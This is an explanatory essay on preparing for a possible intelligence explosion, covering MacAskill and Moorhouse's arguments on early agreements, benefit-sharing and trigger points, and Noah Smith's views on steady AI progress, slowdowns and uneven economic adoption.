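In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some problems besides alignment (making sure that superintelligence reliably does what people intend) need work now. They describe several ways in which people can lose options before superintelligence is there to help. They are arguing against a common view that only alignment needs work now, because an aligned superintelligence can solve everything else and nothing else matters if alignment fails. They accept that some work can wait. For example, someone who screens drug candidates by hand today will achieve little that lasts if AI soon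 does it far faster.

Decisions made before a rapid transition may still affect it, because precedents can last and institutions can be slow to change. Governments are settling norms for autonomous weapons now, and the main treaty on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Treaties take years to negotiate, and presidents and chief executives usually hold office for years, so the people in charge during a rapid transition may be those who took office before it began.

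People will accept some bargains only while they don't know who will win. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might agree in advance to share the benefits of superintelligence, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

The window for agreeing to an equal split would close well before the end of the race. Suppose that the value of resources to a country rises with the square root of its share, so that the first half is worth more than the second. A guaranteed half is then worth about 71% as much as the whole, and a country will accept an equal split only while it thinks its chance of winning everything is below 71%. The agreement becomes impossible when one side is a clear favourite, even if superintelligence is still years away.

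The best reply is that a promise to share may be worthless when it is most needed, because a country with a decisive advantage could break it. If no country ever gains such an advantage, they can bargain later anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for new technologies that make commitments enforceable. Without such technologies, an early agreement would have to do something that the eventual winner can't easily undo, such as spreading data centres and chip production across several countries. The argument from delays doesn't depend on winners keeping their word. It assumes only that institutions will stay slower than AI, which is a much safer assumption.

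A gradual process also has no single event to alert people. If each advance is modest, they may never agree that something serious is under way, a problem MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to a frog in slowly heating water. They propose agreeing in advance on a clearly defined trigger point to mark the start of an intelligence explosion. The trigger would be somewhat arbitrary, like the voting age, but it would give governments a definite point at which to act.

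### If steady progress leads to the same place

Smith doubts that the debate over an intelligence explosion matters much in practice. In a November 2026 essay on Noahpinion, he points out that in about three years AI went from failing at simple sums to solving problems no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. If progress merely continues at this rate, AI will seem godlike within the lifetimes of people now alive.

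He also thinks that slowing AI down would achieve little. If some threshold sets off an explosion, AI will reach it eventually. Halving the pace might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt could prevent the explosion, and he doesn't believe anyone could organise one.

Two to five years could matter a great deal, however, because other things, such as negotiating a treaty, would not slow down with AI. Suppose AI development on the table's slower path took twice as long, while the treaty still took five years. AI would match people in year 8.6, and the last chance to start negotiating would come in year 12.8. That deadline would move from just before parity to about four years after it, when governments would have far better evidence of what they were dealing with. Lawfare describes *AI 2040*, a plan by Kokotajlo and many co-authors to use time in roughly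 this way. In the plan, the United States and China delay superintelligence by making their AI research highly transparent to each other, which reduces the pressure to race.

In his essay, Smith accepts that slowing down might help alignment research catch up if AI improves steadily, but he thinks an explosion would leave the research behind immediately. If he is right, whether people can still correct their mistakes depends on which path AI takes, even if both lead to equally powerful AI.

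His argument is stronger when he questions whether smooth progress in AI would produce smooth changes in the economy. Businesses usually adopt a technology when it becomes useful enough to pay for itself. Productivity in that line of work then rises very quickly for a short time. He cites research on electrification and computerised machines, and calls these bursts "little local Singularities". For example, nearly all of a translator's work might change within two years while a plumber's doesn't noticeably change.

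Many such leaps can add up to gradual change across the economy if occupations cross the threshold at different times. If five out of a hundred occupations cross it each year and each takes two years to change, about ten are changing at any time, and the whole economy takes over twenty years. Electric motors had to be adapted to each kind of factory, but one general AI model can serve many occupations, and a single improvement in its reliability might make it worth using in thirty of them at once. The economy as a whole would then change suddenly, even without a jump in the model's underlying ability.

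Slow adoption could still spread them out again. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that less than three years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and a 50% chance that less than ten years will.
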